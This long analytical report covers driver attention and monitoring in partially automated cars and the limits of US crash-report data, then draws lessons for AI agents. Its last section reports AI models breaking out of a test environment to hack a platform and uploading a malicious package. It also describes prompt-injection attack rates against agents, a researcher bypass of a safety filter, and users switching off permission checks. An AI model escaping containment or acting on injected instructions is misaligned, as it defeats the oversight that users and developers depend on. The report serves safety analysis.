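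When hazards were rare, participants could still tell them from harmless scenes about as well as when they were common, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one. As hazards fell from half the clips to 4%, false alarms fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Carmakers make the same tradeoff when they raise the threshold for automatic emergency braking (AEB) to avoid false braking. The driver and AEB are supposed to back each other up, but because stopped vehicles are rare, both are slower to respond to one.

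Telling participants about the effect and asking them to guard against it made no significant difference. The effect also seems to persist when hazards look obviously dangerous. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) combined the same data with ratings of how dangerous each clip looked. Participants who got feedback on every answer missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when 4% of clips contained hazards as when 50% did. The experiment in which 1% of clips contained hazards had too few hazards to confirm this.

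The 57% figure should be read with some caution because it comes from 32 people who each saw only five hazards among 500 clips. The effect was also much weaker when participants got no feedback after each clip, and it is unclear which condition is closer to real driving. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers supply their own feedback by repeatedly noticing that they did not need to brake.

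Most importantly, a stopped car on a straight highway is in view for many seconds, rather than a third of a second. The figure applies best to someone who only glances up, like the San Antonio driver, whose last looks at the road lasted 0.4 seconds or less. It may be optimistic for older drivers, since the experiment's participants were all between 20 and 35. In related work cited by the NTSB, older participants needed clips of about 450 milliseconds to detect hazards as accurately as younger ones did with 250-millisecond clips.

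Looking away for longer also slows the driver's response after looking back. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, longer glances added half a second to the average response, even though each hazard began only after the driver's eyes had returned to the road. No one crashed after the shorter glances. At 75 mph, a car travels 55 feet in that extra half second. The participants were driving manually, so the delay comes from the glance itself, and automation adds to it only if it leads people to look away for longer.

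A driver who does look still has to work out that the car ahead is stationary. At night in light traffic, the main cue is that its image grows. The rate of growth is roughly *wv*/*d*², where *w* is the car's width, *v* the closing speed and *d* the distance. For a six-foot-wide car approached at 75 mph, the image widens by about 0.1 degrees a second at 600 feet and nine times as fast at 200 feet, when it is too late to stop. A driver who glances at the car from far away may therefore see it without realizing that it has stopped.

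### What owners do on the road

The NTSB cites several studies on public roads in which drivers looked away for longer at a time, or handled phones and screens more, with partial automation than without it. One of them, a four-week field trial by Reagan and colleagues (2025) for IIHS, also compared an earlier and a later generation of one carmaker's system. The later version steered for longer without interruption, and its drivers spent considerably more time on other tasks.

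This result casts doubt on the idea that better technology will gradually solve the problem, because drivers get more used to not intervening when a system needs their help less often. The NTSB notes that drivers may learn to trust the car on straight, quiet roads, like the one in the San Antonio crash.

Drivers also routinely fail to follow the instructions. In a study by Mueller and colleagues (2025), people using a system that required hands on the wheel got an initial hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about twenty times an hour at 65 mph. The figure may overstate how often they let go, because some warnings may have gone to people holding the wheel too lightly for the sensor to detect. Warnings this frequent, usually with no danger in sight, are easy to treat as a chore.

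Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of partially automated cars from three manufacturers. The share who were comfortable treating the system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% depending on the brand, although all three systems needed constant supervision. In all three groups, owners said they were more likely to do other things with the system on, and believed this was safer than doing them while driving manually.

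Different brands attract different buyers, so the survey cannot show how much of the gap comes from the cars' design or marketing. Still, a fourfold difference between systems at the same level of automation suggests that owners learn very little about their role from the label "Level 2".

### Ways to keep drivers engaged

Carmakers have mostly monitored drivers by measuring force on the steering wheel, and people learn to apply enough to pass the check. Tesla users interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described nudging the wheel to show that they were there, and one found it hard to do this without accidentally switching Autopilot off. Victor and colleagues' result suggests that even keeping hands on the wheel doesn't ensure that a driver will prevent a crash, since seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the hands-on groups had their hands on the wheel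 beforehand.

Gaze cameras measure something closer to attention, but the results depend heavily on the rule applied to the readings. The table compares Ford's rule, the rule Euro NCAP uses for its top ratings, and the reminder Victor and colleagues gave the 16 drivers with the manual.

| Rule | Alert for one long look away | Alert for repeated looks away | Look at the road that resets it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
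| Ford Mustang Mach-E (2022) | 5 seconds | None | Usually 0.2 seconds |
| Euro NCAP | 3 seconds | 10 seconds in any 30 | 2 seconds |
| Victor and colleagues | 3.4 seconds | Mostly away for 12 seconds | 2 seconds |

Euro NCAP's rule is much stricter than Ford's, but as the NTSB describes it, a driver could still look away 59% of the time without getting an alert, by alternating 2.9 seconds away from the road with 2 seconds on it. The equivalent figure for Ford's timer is 96%. The experimental rule was nearly as strict as Euro NCAP's, yet five of the 16 drivers crashed. A badly placed camera doesn't explain those crashes, because a researcher in the back seat applied the rule by watching video of the driver's face. Adopting the European thresholds in the United States would probably reduce long glances, but it would not help drivers who are looking at the obstacle and expect the car to stop.

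The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no such requirement, so the closest thing to a standard there is a set of ratings from IIHS. In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable (Lexus Teammate), two marginal and 11 poor. The 11 included Ford's system in the Mustang Mach-E and both of Tesla's systems, which IIHS tested with software that predated the December 2023 recall. IIHS (2026) lists no newer ratings among its announcements from May to October.

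The NTSB says that IIHS rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, but the rating was good only by comparison. Ford's system came very close to meeting every monitoring requirement, but it did not detect when a driver was holding a phone-sized foam block. It was also one of only four systems to meet all the requirements for attention reminders, even though a 0.2-second look resets its timer.

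Those requirements work better for a driver who has fallen ill or is flouting the rules than for one approaching a stopped car. IIHS wants an alert that engages two senses within ten seconds of the driver disengaging. If a driver at 75 mph looks away just as a stopped car comes into view 1,300 feet ahead, an alert ten seconds later would leave less than two seconds, too little time to react and stop.

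Lockouts penalize drivers who ignore alerts. IIHS wants the car to start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. Only General Motors' system did all three. Like Tesla's suspensions, a lockout does not affect a driver who never sets off an alert.

Shared steering gives the driver something to do. The car yields to a light push on the wheel and holds its lane less precisely, so the driver can feel when to help steer. The NTSB cites Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) as finding that this improves engagement. Drivers may therefore supervise a system better if it steers slightly worse, although such a system is hard to advertise. The method also requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Of the systems that IIHS tested, only General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's two systems switched lane centring off when the driver steered within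 the lane.

De Winter, at Delft University of Technology, has worked on a more radical design in which the human drives and the automation takes over only when an eye tracker detects that the driver is distracted. People would not have to supervise the automation, but it would still need to be good enough to drive while they are distracted.

### The case for better monitoring

The experiments that show the limits of monitoring also provide the best evidence that it changes behaviour. Among Victor and colleagues' first 30 drivers, who got no reminders, 11.3% of a typical driver's glances away from the road lasted more than two seconds, compared with 7.0% among the 16 who got reminders and a manual. Glances of more than four seconds fell from 1.3% to 0.4%, and those of more than eight seconds disappeared. The manual may account for part of this, because the researchers introduced it together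 with the reminders. But the reductions are large, and long glances are clearly dangerous. In the later groups, 72% of drivers also avoided the obstacle.

Monitoring might identify some of the drivers who trust the car too much. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) re-examined recordings of 54 participants and found that three patterns of behaviour before the obstacle appeared were associated with crashing. So far the evidence comes from one group of people on one track, but if such patterns also predict crashes among other drivers on real roads, a car could respond to them before anything goes wrong, perhaps by handing back the steering.

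There is a good case for requiring stricter monitoring, but it is probably not enough on its own. Even with close to ideal monitoring and explicit training, about a quarter of the drivers hit an obstacle they had time to avoid.

### From the test track to the highway

That share could be lower in real traffic, where people have much more to lose. The participants knew they were in an experiment, two researchers rode with them, there was no other traffic, and the dummy did not look like a real car. Some of those who hit the bag said doing so probably wasn't dangerous, and two of the five said they had decided not to intervene.

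It could also be too low. Half an hour of faultless driving was enough to build this much trust, and owners have months of it. Owners also travel faster and don't get classroom training a few days before they meet an obstacle. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues write in *Automation Aftereffects* that it is unknown how far simulator findings about automation's lingering effects on driving apply to real roads. There is no obvious way to settle this by experiment, because researchers can't park a car in a fast lane to test whether drivers stop.

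Road studies avoid the artificial setting but seldom capture an encounter with a stopped vehicle. If a driver meets one at highway speed once in 100,000 miles, the illustrative rate used earlier, a trial with 50 cars covering 1,000 miles each would have at most an even chance of recording an encounter. Such a trial can measure where drivers look, but measuring how often looking away ends in a collision would require the crash records of a whole fleet.

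## Mandatory crash reports and crash rates

Since 2021, NHTSA has collected reports of crashes involving driving automation under its Standing General Order (SGO). These reports are the closest thing the United States has to crash records for whole fleets. They have helped the agency find dangerous products, but they cannot show which carmaker's system is safest, because carmakers differ enormously in how many of their own crashes they hear about.

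### What companies have to report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to named companies, including carmakers, parts suppliers and Comma. They must report a crash on a public road if a Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to its end, and if the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. The injured person or the airbag can be in any vehicle in the crash.

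Even a failed attempt to switch the system on counts as engagement. The 30-second window prevents companies from leaving out crashes in which the system switched off just before impact, but it also includes crashes in which the driver had been back in control for 20 seconds or more. A system recorded as "engaged" in these data therefore may not have been driving at the moment of impact.

A company must report a crash within five calendar days of having "notice" of it. A news story, a lawsuit or a customer's complaint counts as notice, even if the company hasn't checked it. The deadline doesn't apply to crashes the company never hears about. Companies that file late or false reports can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

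The amendment took effect on June 16, 2025, and relaxed some of the rules, including the one-day deadline for reporting the most serious crashes. Towing alone also no longer makes a Level 2 crash reportable. (The NTSB's 2026 report still lists towing among the Level 2 criteria, but the order now limits it to Level 3 and above.) If a car using a Level 2 system hits a stopped vehicle hard enough to need towing, but no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital, the crash no longer appears in the data. Comparisons of counts from before and after June 2025 have to allow for this change.

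NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets and updates them monthly. Companies can ask the agency to withhold three items as confidential: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed for), and the narrative of the crash. These are probably the most useful items for working out why a car hit a stopped vehicle.

The order runs until April 2028. NHTSA also needs the White House budget office's approval to collect the reports, and its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* requests a three-year reinstatement of the earlier approval. NHTSA had invited comments in March 2026 and received fourteen. One of them, Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, calls mandatory reporting "essential". The Department of Transportation's spring 2025 agenda also included a proposed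 rule that would write most of the order into regulation, according to the law firm Sidley. A regulation would be harder to let lapse than an order with an end date.

### Tesla's 2,439 reports

The NTSB counted the Level 2 reports that carmakers filed between July 2021 and December 2025.

| Carmaker | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| Tesla | 2,439 |
| Next highest | 99 |
| Third highest | 60 |
| Eight other makers | 10 to 31 each |
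| Nine other makers | Fewer than 10 each |

Tesla accounts for about 85% of the total. Ford is among the eight makers in the middle. NHTSA's online charts show 31 reports for Ford, while the underlying files show 35, probably because NHTSA decided that some of the crashes did not need to be reported.

Much of the gap comes from the automatic crash data that Tesla receives. NHTSA gave this as its reason for not comparing makers by their counts in the Autopilot review. Tesla lists wireless data as the source of 83% of its reports. Across all makers, 74% of reports list wireless data as the source, but Tesla filed 95% of those. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, also warns against comparing makers by their counts.

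Wireless reporting probably explains only part of Tesla's higher count. The NTSB's percentages imply that Tesla learned of roughly 400 crashes in other ways, such as complaints and claims, while all the other makers together learned of a little over 300 in those ways. Tesla would probably still have the most reports if no car could report its own crash. That could be because Tesla owners drive many more miles with the system on, because they crash more often per mile, or both. The order doesn't require companies to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

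### How detection can reverse a ranking

Suppose two carmakers' customers each drive a billion miles with driver assistance on. The figures below are invented.

| | Maker A | Maker B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes that meet the criteria | 200 | 400 |
| Share the maker learns about | 90% | 10% |
| Reports filed | 180 | 40 |

Both companies have obeyed the order, but Maker A files four and a half times as many reports as the other company, even though Maker A's system has half as many crashes.

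The expected number of reports is *mcd*, where *m* is the number of miles driven with the system on, *c* is the number of reportable crashes per mile, and *d* is the share of those crashes that the maker learns about. Only *c* measures safety, and nobody can calculate it from the number of reports filed under the order without also knowing *m* and *d*.

Tesla filed about 70 times as many reports as Ford. If Tesla's customers drove ten times as many miles with the system on as Ford's, and Tesla was seven times as likely to learn of a crash, the two systems would have the same crash rate. If Tesla's customers drove twenty times as many miles instead, Ford's crash rate would be twice Tesla's. These ratios are hypothetical, not estimates, but they show why the raw counts can't be used to determine which system has the higher crash rate.

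The reports are much better for finding patterns that deserve investigation, because that doesn't require a rate. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that NHTSA opened its case against Comma in September 2026 after learning of five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles. It learned of them through SGO reports, a consumer complaint and contact with police. In one, a Toyota fitted with a Comma device hit a stopped emergency vehicle on a Louisiana highway. Five similar crashes among an estimated 30,000 devices were enough to justify an investigation, even though nobody knew how many others had gone unreported.

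### How Ford found out about its two fatal crashes

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash 13 days after it happened, when staff who monitor an owners' forum saw the driver's post. They got the police report the next day and filed with NHTSA.

Ford took longer to learn of the Philadelphia crash, which killed two people. A month after the crash, a state police officer asked an NTSB investigator whether the agency had any experience with BlueCruise. The NTSB then contacted Ford, which learned of the crash on April 4, 2024, 32 days after it happened.

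About two seconds after impact, the Philadelphia car's emergency-call system started dialling, with a recorded message that a Mustang Mach-E had been in a frontal crash at 64 mph and that its airbags had deployed. The call took about seven minutes and several attempts to connect, and it may have gone to an emergency centre across the river in New Jersey. Ford collected data about the call, but the data did not include whether BlueCruise was on. Ford therefore apparently had a record of a serious crash but could not tell from it that the crash was reportable. The San Antonio car made no call, probably because the feature is off until the owner sets it up.

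Both cars were also in programmes that sent Ford data about how BlueCruise was working. Ford designed the programmes to evaluate the system rather than to find crashes, and the data did not include airbag deployment.

The sources of Ford's 35 reports suggest that these two crashes were not unusual.

| How Ford learned of the crash | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| The driver or a representative | 16 |
| A complaint to NHTSA | 2 |
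| Wireless data | 2 |
| NTSB inquiry | 1 |
| Search of social media | 1 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 1 |
| Ford's own test driving | 1 |
| Unknown | 11 |

Neither of the two reports attributed to wireless data is a clear case of a customer's car alerting Ford. One involved a test of a system still in development, and in the other, according to its description, the driver told Ford. Some of the 11 crashes with unknown sources may be better examples.

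Driver reports are a poor way to learn about the worst crashes, because some drivers die and others, as in Philadelphia, face prosecution and have good reason not to contact the manufacturer. Driver reports probably work best for minor crashes in which the driver blames the car.

The NTSB concluded that the SGO data probably do not show the full extent of Level 2 crashes. After its report, the NTSB (2026) wrote to NHTSA in April 2026, asking it to require new Level 2 cars to notify their manufacturer of any crash that meets the reporting criteria (recommendation H-26-2). This looks feasible, since Tesla's cars already send such data and Ford's emergency-call system detects airbag deployment. It would make manufacturers' crash counts much easier to compare, though only as new cars replaced old ones, and mileage data would still be missing.

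### What the recorders leave out

Even when a manufacturer learns of a crash promptly, the car may not have recorded what investigators need. US rules don't require cars to have an event data recorder (EDR), though NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of 2021 models have one. The rules do set standards for EDRs, which cover basic measurements such as speed and braking. They don't require any data about partial automation or automatic emergency braking (AEB), so what the Fords recorded about these systems was voluntary.

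The BlueCruise module stored two seconds of data before the Philadelphia crash and nothing about the San Antonio crash. Its saved images were only 120 by 160 pixels. To read the data, investigators needed Ford's technicians and a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system (DMS). Without that help, according to the NTSB, neither its investigators nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on. Police who don't ask the manufacturer will probably record such a crash as ordinary inattention.

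The drivers received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the San Antonio crash and 26 seconds before the Philadelphia crash. Investigators know about these earlier alerts only because both cars happened to be in a limited random sample from which Ford collected such data. The driver monitoring system's own record did not go back that far.

The European Union has stricter rules than the United States. The table compares the EU rules, as the NTSB describes them, with the US rules and with what the NTSB now wants.

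| | United States | European Union | NTSB's 2026 recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must cars have a recorder? | No | Yes, new models since July 2022 and all new cars since July 2024 | All new Level 2 cars must record the data below |
| Time covered before a crash | 5 seconds, extended to 20 by a 2024 amendment | 30 seconds | Not specified |
| Data on automation and AEB | None required | Whether each safety and accident-avoidance system was on and how it activated | Availability, engagement, refusals to activate, alerts to the driver, and faults |

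A 30-second record of alerts would have included all three that the Ford drivers received, while a 20-second record would have included one. The EU rules cover adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, so the NTSB reasons that they in effect cover partial automation, though they don't mention it by name.

None of these requirements clearly covers what the radar and camera detected. A European record could show that AEB was on and did not brake, which investigators already knew about the San Antonio car, but it might not show why. The NTSB's list is a minimum, and NHTSA could add detections and confidence scores. Those would be the most valuable additions for learning why cars hit stopped vehicles.

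### Nine years of recommendations

The NTSB first asked for better data in 2017, after the Williston crash. It asked the Department of Transportation to define the data needed to understand how an automated system behaved in a crash (H-17-37), and it asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for what new cars record (H-17-39). It also asked NHTSA to set a standard reporting format and require manufacturers to report incidents, crashes and the miles driven with automation on (H-17-40).

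By 2020, neither the department nor NHTSA had taken appropriate action, and the NTSB classified all three responses as unacceptable. The SGO followed in 2021 and met part of the request for reports. When NHTSA proposed longer EDR recordings in 2022, the NTSB objected that the proposal did not address automation. NHTSA adopted the longer recordings in December 2024 without adding automation data. It had also planned to begin work on a rule to add such data but dropped the plan in 2025.

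In its March 2026 report, the NTSB classified all three recommendations as "Closed—Unacceptable Action/Superseded". In letters to NHTSA, it replaced them with two new ones, the request for automatic crash notification and H-26-3, a request for the recorder data listed in the table.

The new recommendations are more specific, which may make them easier to carry out, but neither covers mileage. H-17-40 did, and with those figures NHTSA could have begun to calculate crash rates from the reports it has been collecting since 2021. Dropping mileage seems a mistake, because even with better crash detection, nobody could calculate a crash rate without it.

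### Crash rates with and without the systems

Some researchers avoid these reporting problems by comparing the overall crash rates of cars that have a system with those of similar cars that don't. This method doesn't require knowing whether the system was on in any particular crash.

The NTSB cites studies from 2015, 2017 and 2022 as showing that forward collision warning (FCW) and AEB prevent some crashes and make others less severe. These findings are compatible with the failures in San Antonio and Philadelphia, because the systems can help on average across rear-end crashes at all speeds even if they do almost nothing for a car approaching a stopped vehicle at 75 mph in the dark.

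Partial automation has no comparable record of reducing crashes. In a 2024 study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Cicchino compared Nissan Rogues (model years 2017 to 2019) and BMWs (2013 to 2017) that had partial automation with the same or similar cars with only crash-avoidance features such as FCW, AEB and lane departure warning. After allowing for differences such as headlight quality and visibility, she found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation. IIHS concluded that these systems are conveniences rather than safety features.

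That comparison is the right way to judge what partial automation adds, because both groups of cars had crash-avoidance features. If a carmaker compares its newest cars with older ones that lack AEB, the benefit of AEB can look like a benefit of automated steering.

But a finding of no difference is only weak evidence that these systems have no effect, because owners use them for only part of their driving. Suppose a system is on for 10% of a car's miles and the risk per mile is otherwise the same everywhere. If the system halves the risk of a crash while it is on, the car's overall crash rate falls by only 5%. If it doubles the risk, the overall rate rises by 10%. Differences that small are hard to distinguish from the effects of differences between the people who buy each version of a car. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that partial automation makes driving safer, but it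 doesn't rule out a modest benefit or harm while the system is on.

The cars were also old, and the study included neither Tesla's Autopilot nor Ford's BlueCruise. Newer systems may detect more, but they may also leave drivers less attentive, as the field trial by Reagan and colleagues suggested. It is hard to guess which effect is larger.

### Carmakers' own figures

Tesla reported one crash per 4.85 million miles driven on Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022. Unlike the SGO data, this rate accounts for miles driven, but it is hard to find a fair figure to compare it with.

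One problem is that crash rates don't all count the same crashes. Tesla's rates typically cover only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar device, and airbags deploy in just 18% of police-recorded crashes, as noted earlier. Even if Tesla's cars crashed exactly as often as other cars, comparing their airbag crashes with all police-recorded crashes would make them look more than five times as safe (1 ÷ 0.18 = 5.6).

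The type of road also affects these comparisons, because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are no junctions or pedestrians. Suppose that cars crash once every 5 million miles on highways and once every million miles on other roads, and that driver assistance makes no difference on either. If people use it only on highways, the rate with assistance is one crash per 5 million miles. If they split their unassisted driving evenly between the two kinds of road, the rate without assistance is six crashes per 10 million miles, or one per 1.7 million. The system would appear to make driving three times as safe even though it had no effect. Comparing Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas driven manually would not remove this problem.

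When conditions get difficult, drivers also tend to switch assistance off, or the system hands back control, so the harder miles count as manual driving. The 30-second rule corrects for this in the crash count but not in the mileage.

Dividing the billion hands-free miles Ford announced by its 35 SGO reports gives a misleading rate of about one crash per 29 million miles, nearly six times as good as Tesla's figure. The dates and driving modes do not match exactly, but the larger problem is how crashes came to be included in the 35. Both fatal Mach-E crashes were counted, one because the driver posted about it online and the other because a police officer asked the NTSB for help.

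## Design lessons for other AI systems

Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA who testified against Tesla in the Key Largo case, thinks the use of AI in cars offers warnings for AI in general. She made this argument in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). In her view, driving software and large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, both make statistical guesses from training data without understanding their situation.

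Cummings draws five conclusions. Automation moves human error from driving to coding, its failures are hard to predict, and estimating probabilities is no substitute for judgement. Models also need constant updating, and one fault can disrupt a whole system, as when stalled robotaxis block emergency vehicles. Her best example is a driverless Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. According to Cruise, a model estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected laser measurements that located it correctly. Cummings wants regulators to set operating boundaries for such systems instead of deferring to industry. She applies the same conclusions to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker" in *Deploying AI*, a set of slides.

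The shared statistical principle is the weakest part of this argument. Ford's 65 mph rule and five-second timer are ordinary written rules, and they would cause the same trouble in a car with no learned component. Cummings also wrote that language models cannot assess whether their own estimates are good enough, which now looks too strong. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic adds that the agent may not stop at the right moments. Her contrast between a language model that gives you nonsense and a car that can kill you is also out of date, because agents like Claude Code now run commands and can delete files.

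In both cars and these agents, though, the automation works nearly all the time, and the maker relies on a person to catch the rare failure. The crashes suggest five lessons for designing systems that work this way.

### Test whether the supervisor catches errors

In an experiment on Volvo's test track, 28% of the drivers whose car did not brake hit the obstacle, although reminders had kept most of them watching the road. The experiment showed that watching the road does not ensure that a driver will prevent a crash, which would have been easy to overlook without a test.

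Anthropic ran a similar experiment on people supervising Claude Code, a programming agent that used to ask its user by default before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the study, in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session and the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

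Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. But real users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are harmless. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, which suggests that people check more carefully when requests are infrequent and require thought.

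Being careful in general doesn't seem to prevent lapses in oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents did this more often than those who knew of none. The sample was not representative, and the survey can't show whether knowing about incidents changed anyone's habits.

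Doctors have taken part in more controlled studies. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then again after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust much as half an hour of faultless driving did in the Volvo. Then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table compares how people did when the automation failed.

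| Supervisors | Failure | Share who still got it right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo test drivers | Car did not brake for an obstacle | 72% |
| Paid software testers | Agent asked to run a dangerous command | 14% |
| Very experienced radiologists | Wrong rating of a mammogram | 46% (82% when the suggestion was right) |
| Inexperienced radiologists | Wrong rating of a mammogram | 20% (80% when the suggestion was right) |
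| Dermatology doctors who had first answered correctly | Wrong answer to a medical question | 65% |

The dermatology doctors improved overall, from 70.8% to 82.6% correct. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. This net gain makes the system useful as an adviser, but it doesn't make the doctors a reliable check on the system. When doctors judged that a cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, only 8 of 23 kept their own right answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random.

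Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's, after adjustment. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

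In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists were led into error by adopting a wrong AI output in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the model was wrong in just 120 observations, so its mistakes misled them 10% of the time, which is still far better than the coding testers' result. A developer who wants to count human review as a safeguard should report the 10% figure, because the 0.2% figure mostly reflects how accurate the model is.

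Supervising an AI agent differs from supervising a car in how much time people have to respond and how often mistakes can be undone. A driver at 75 mph has a few seconds, whereas a programmer can leave an agent's request on the screen over lunch. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface are irreversible. People can also supervise an agent without approving each action. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, and it may be, but the figures don't show whether the interruptions catch anything dangerous. Some settings also leave less room for error than these numbers suggest. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*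 that agents act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can cascade.

### Enforce limits in the system

Tesla told drivers in its manual that Autosteer was for highways, but George McGee was still able to use it on Card Sound Road. Ford limited hands-free driving to mapped roads, which was the better design because it did not depend on drivers having read the manual.

AI developers have also set limits that did not hold. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

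Claude Code's automated check is now designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave the automatic mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic also routes restricted biology requests from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026), so that limit holds whether or not the user knows the rules.

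A system can enforce a limit only if it can detect when the limit applies. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

This is easier for cars, because a map and a satellite fix are enough to tell whether a car is on an approved highway. Whether a biology question is dangerous can depend on who is asking and why. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug whose developers had to isolate toxic components of snake venom. No list of forbidden topics would separate that work from a poisoner's, so AI developers end up with a learned filter that blocks some legitimate questions and allows some dangerous ones.

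### Tie the feature to its safety layer

Ford let drivers use BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off. It also let them drive hands-free at 80 mph, well above the highest speed at which the rating programmes had tested emergency braking.

Programming agents give users many ways to turn off safeguards, and warnings evidently don't stop people who find a safeguard annoying. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting that disables all permission requests. The company calls this setting "unsafe in most situations", and the setting's name includes the word "dangerously", but a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had also written standing rules that let some commands run without a request.

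The automatic mode removes part of this problem by ignoring standing rules broad enough to let any code run. It also sensibly goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Unlike a car at highway speed, an agent can wait for the answer.

How much an automatic review layer matters depends on the agent it protects. In tests commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. With safeguards off, the attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models. Each company's automatic review reduced those rates, to 5.8% for OpenAI and zero for Anthropic. OpenAI has since updated its review system. In these tests, switching off review roughly tripled the risk for OpenAI's agent but made little difference for Anthropic's against this type of attack.

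It is harder for outsiders to judge whether a system is being used within its tested range. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that the automatic mode would become the default in most Claude apps, but the safety data it published were specifically for Claude Code. The company may well have tested the other apps too, but customers can't tell. Similarly, a Mach-E owner couldn't tell from a good rating how the car would brake at 75 mph.

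A blanket ban on bypassing safeguards would go too far for software. A programmer can run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no outside damage, so permission requests add very little protection there. Ordinary drivers have no such place to use BlueCruise. Agents should let users bypass permission requests only inside a sandbox. Anthropic notes that sandboxes take effort to maintain, which is probably why many people skip both the sandbox and the requests.

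### Disclose thresholds

With its undisclosed 65 mph rule, Ford accepted that its system would miss some vehicles in order to reduce false braking. AI companies face the same tradeoff with filters against misuse, since a filter adjusted to block fewer legitimate requests will also miss more misuse.

They also face the same base-rate problem. Suppose one biology request in 100,000 comes from someone planning harm, and a filter catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. By the formula given earlier for emergency braking, only about one flagged request in 1,000 would come from someone planning harm.

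Anthropic accepted a great deal of this inconvenience when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. It deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at launch, and said so. For hacking-related requests, it set a wide "safety margin", knowingly blocking requests that were probably harmless. After Amazon researchers found a way around the filter, Anthropic retrained it to stop that technique in over 99% of cases, and disclosed that the new version would flag more ordinary programming work.

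In August the company announced an update that reduced biology blocks by about 85%. It said it had verified that the filter would still "generally trigger" on dangerous content, but gave no figure for how much more now gets through. NHTSA's closing report on false braking in Teslas also lacked a figure for misses. A drop in false alarms is an improvement only if misses haven't risen, so outsiders need both figures to judge it.

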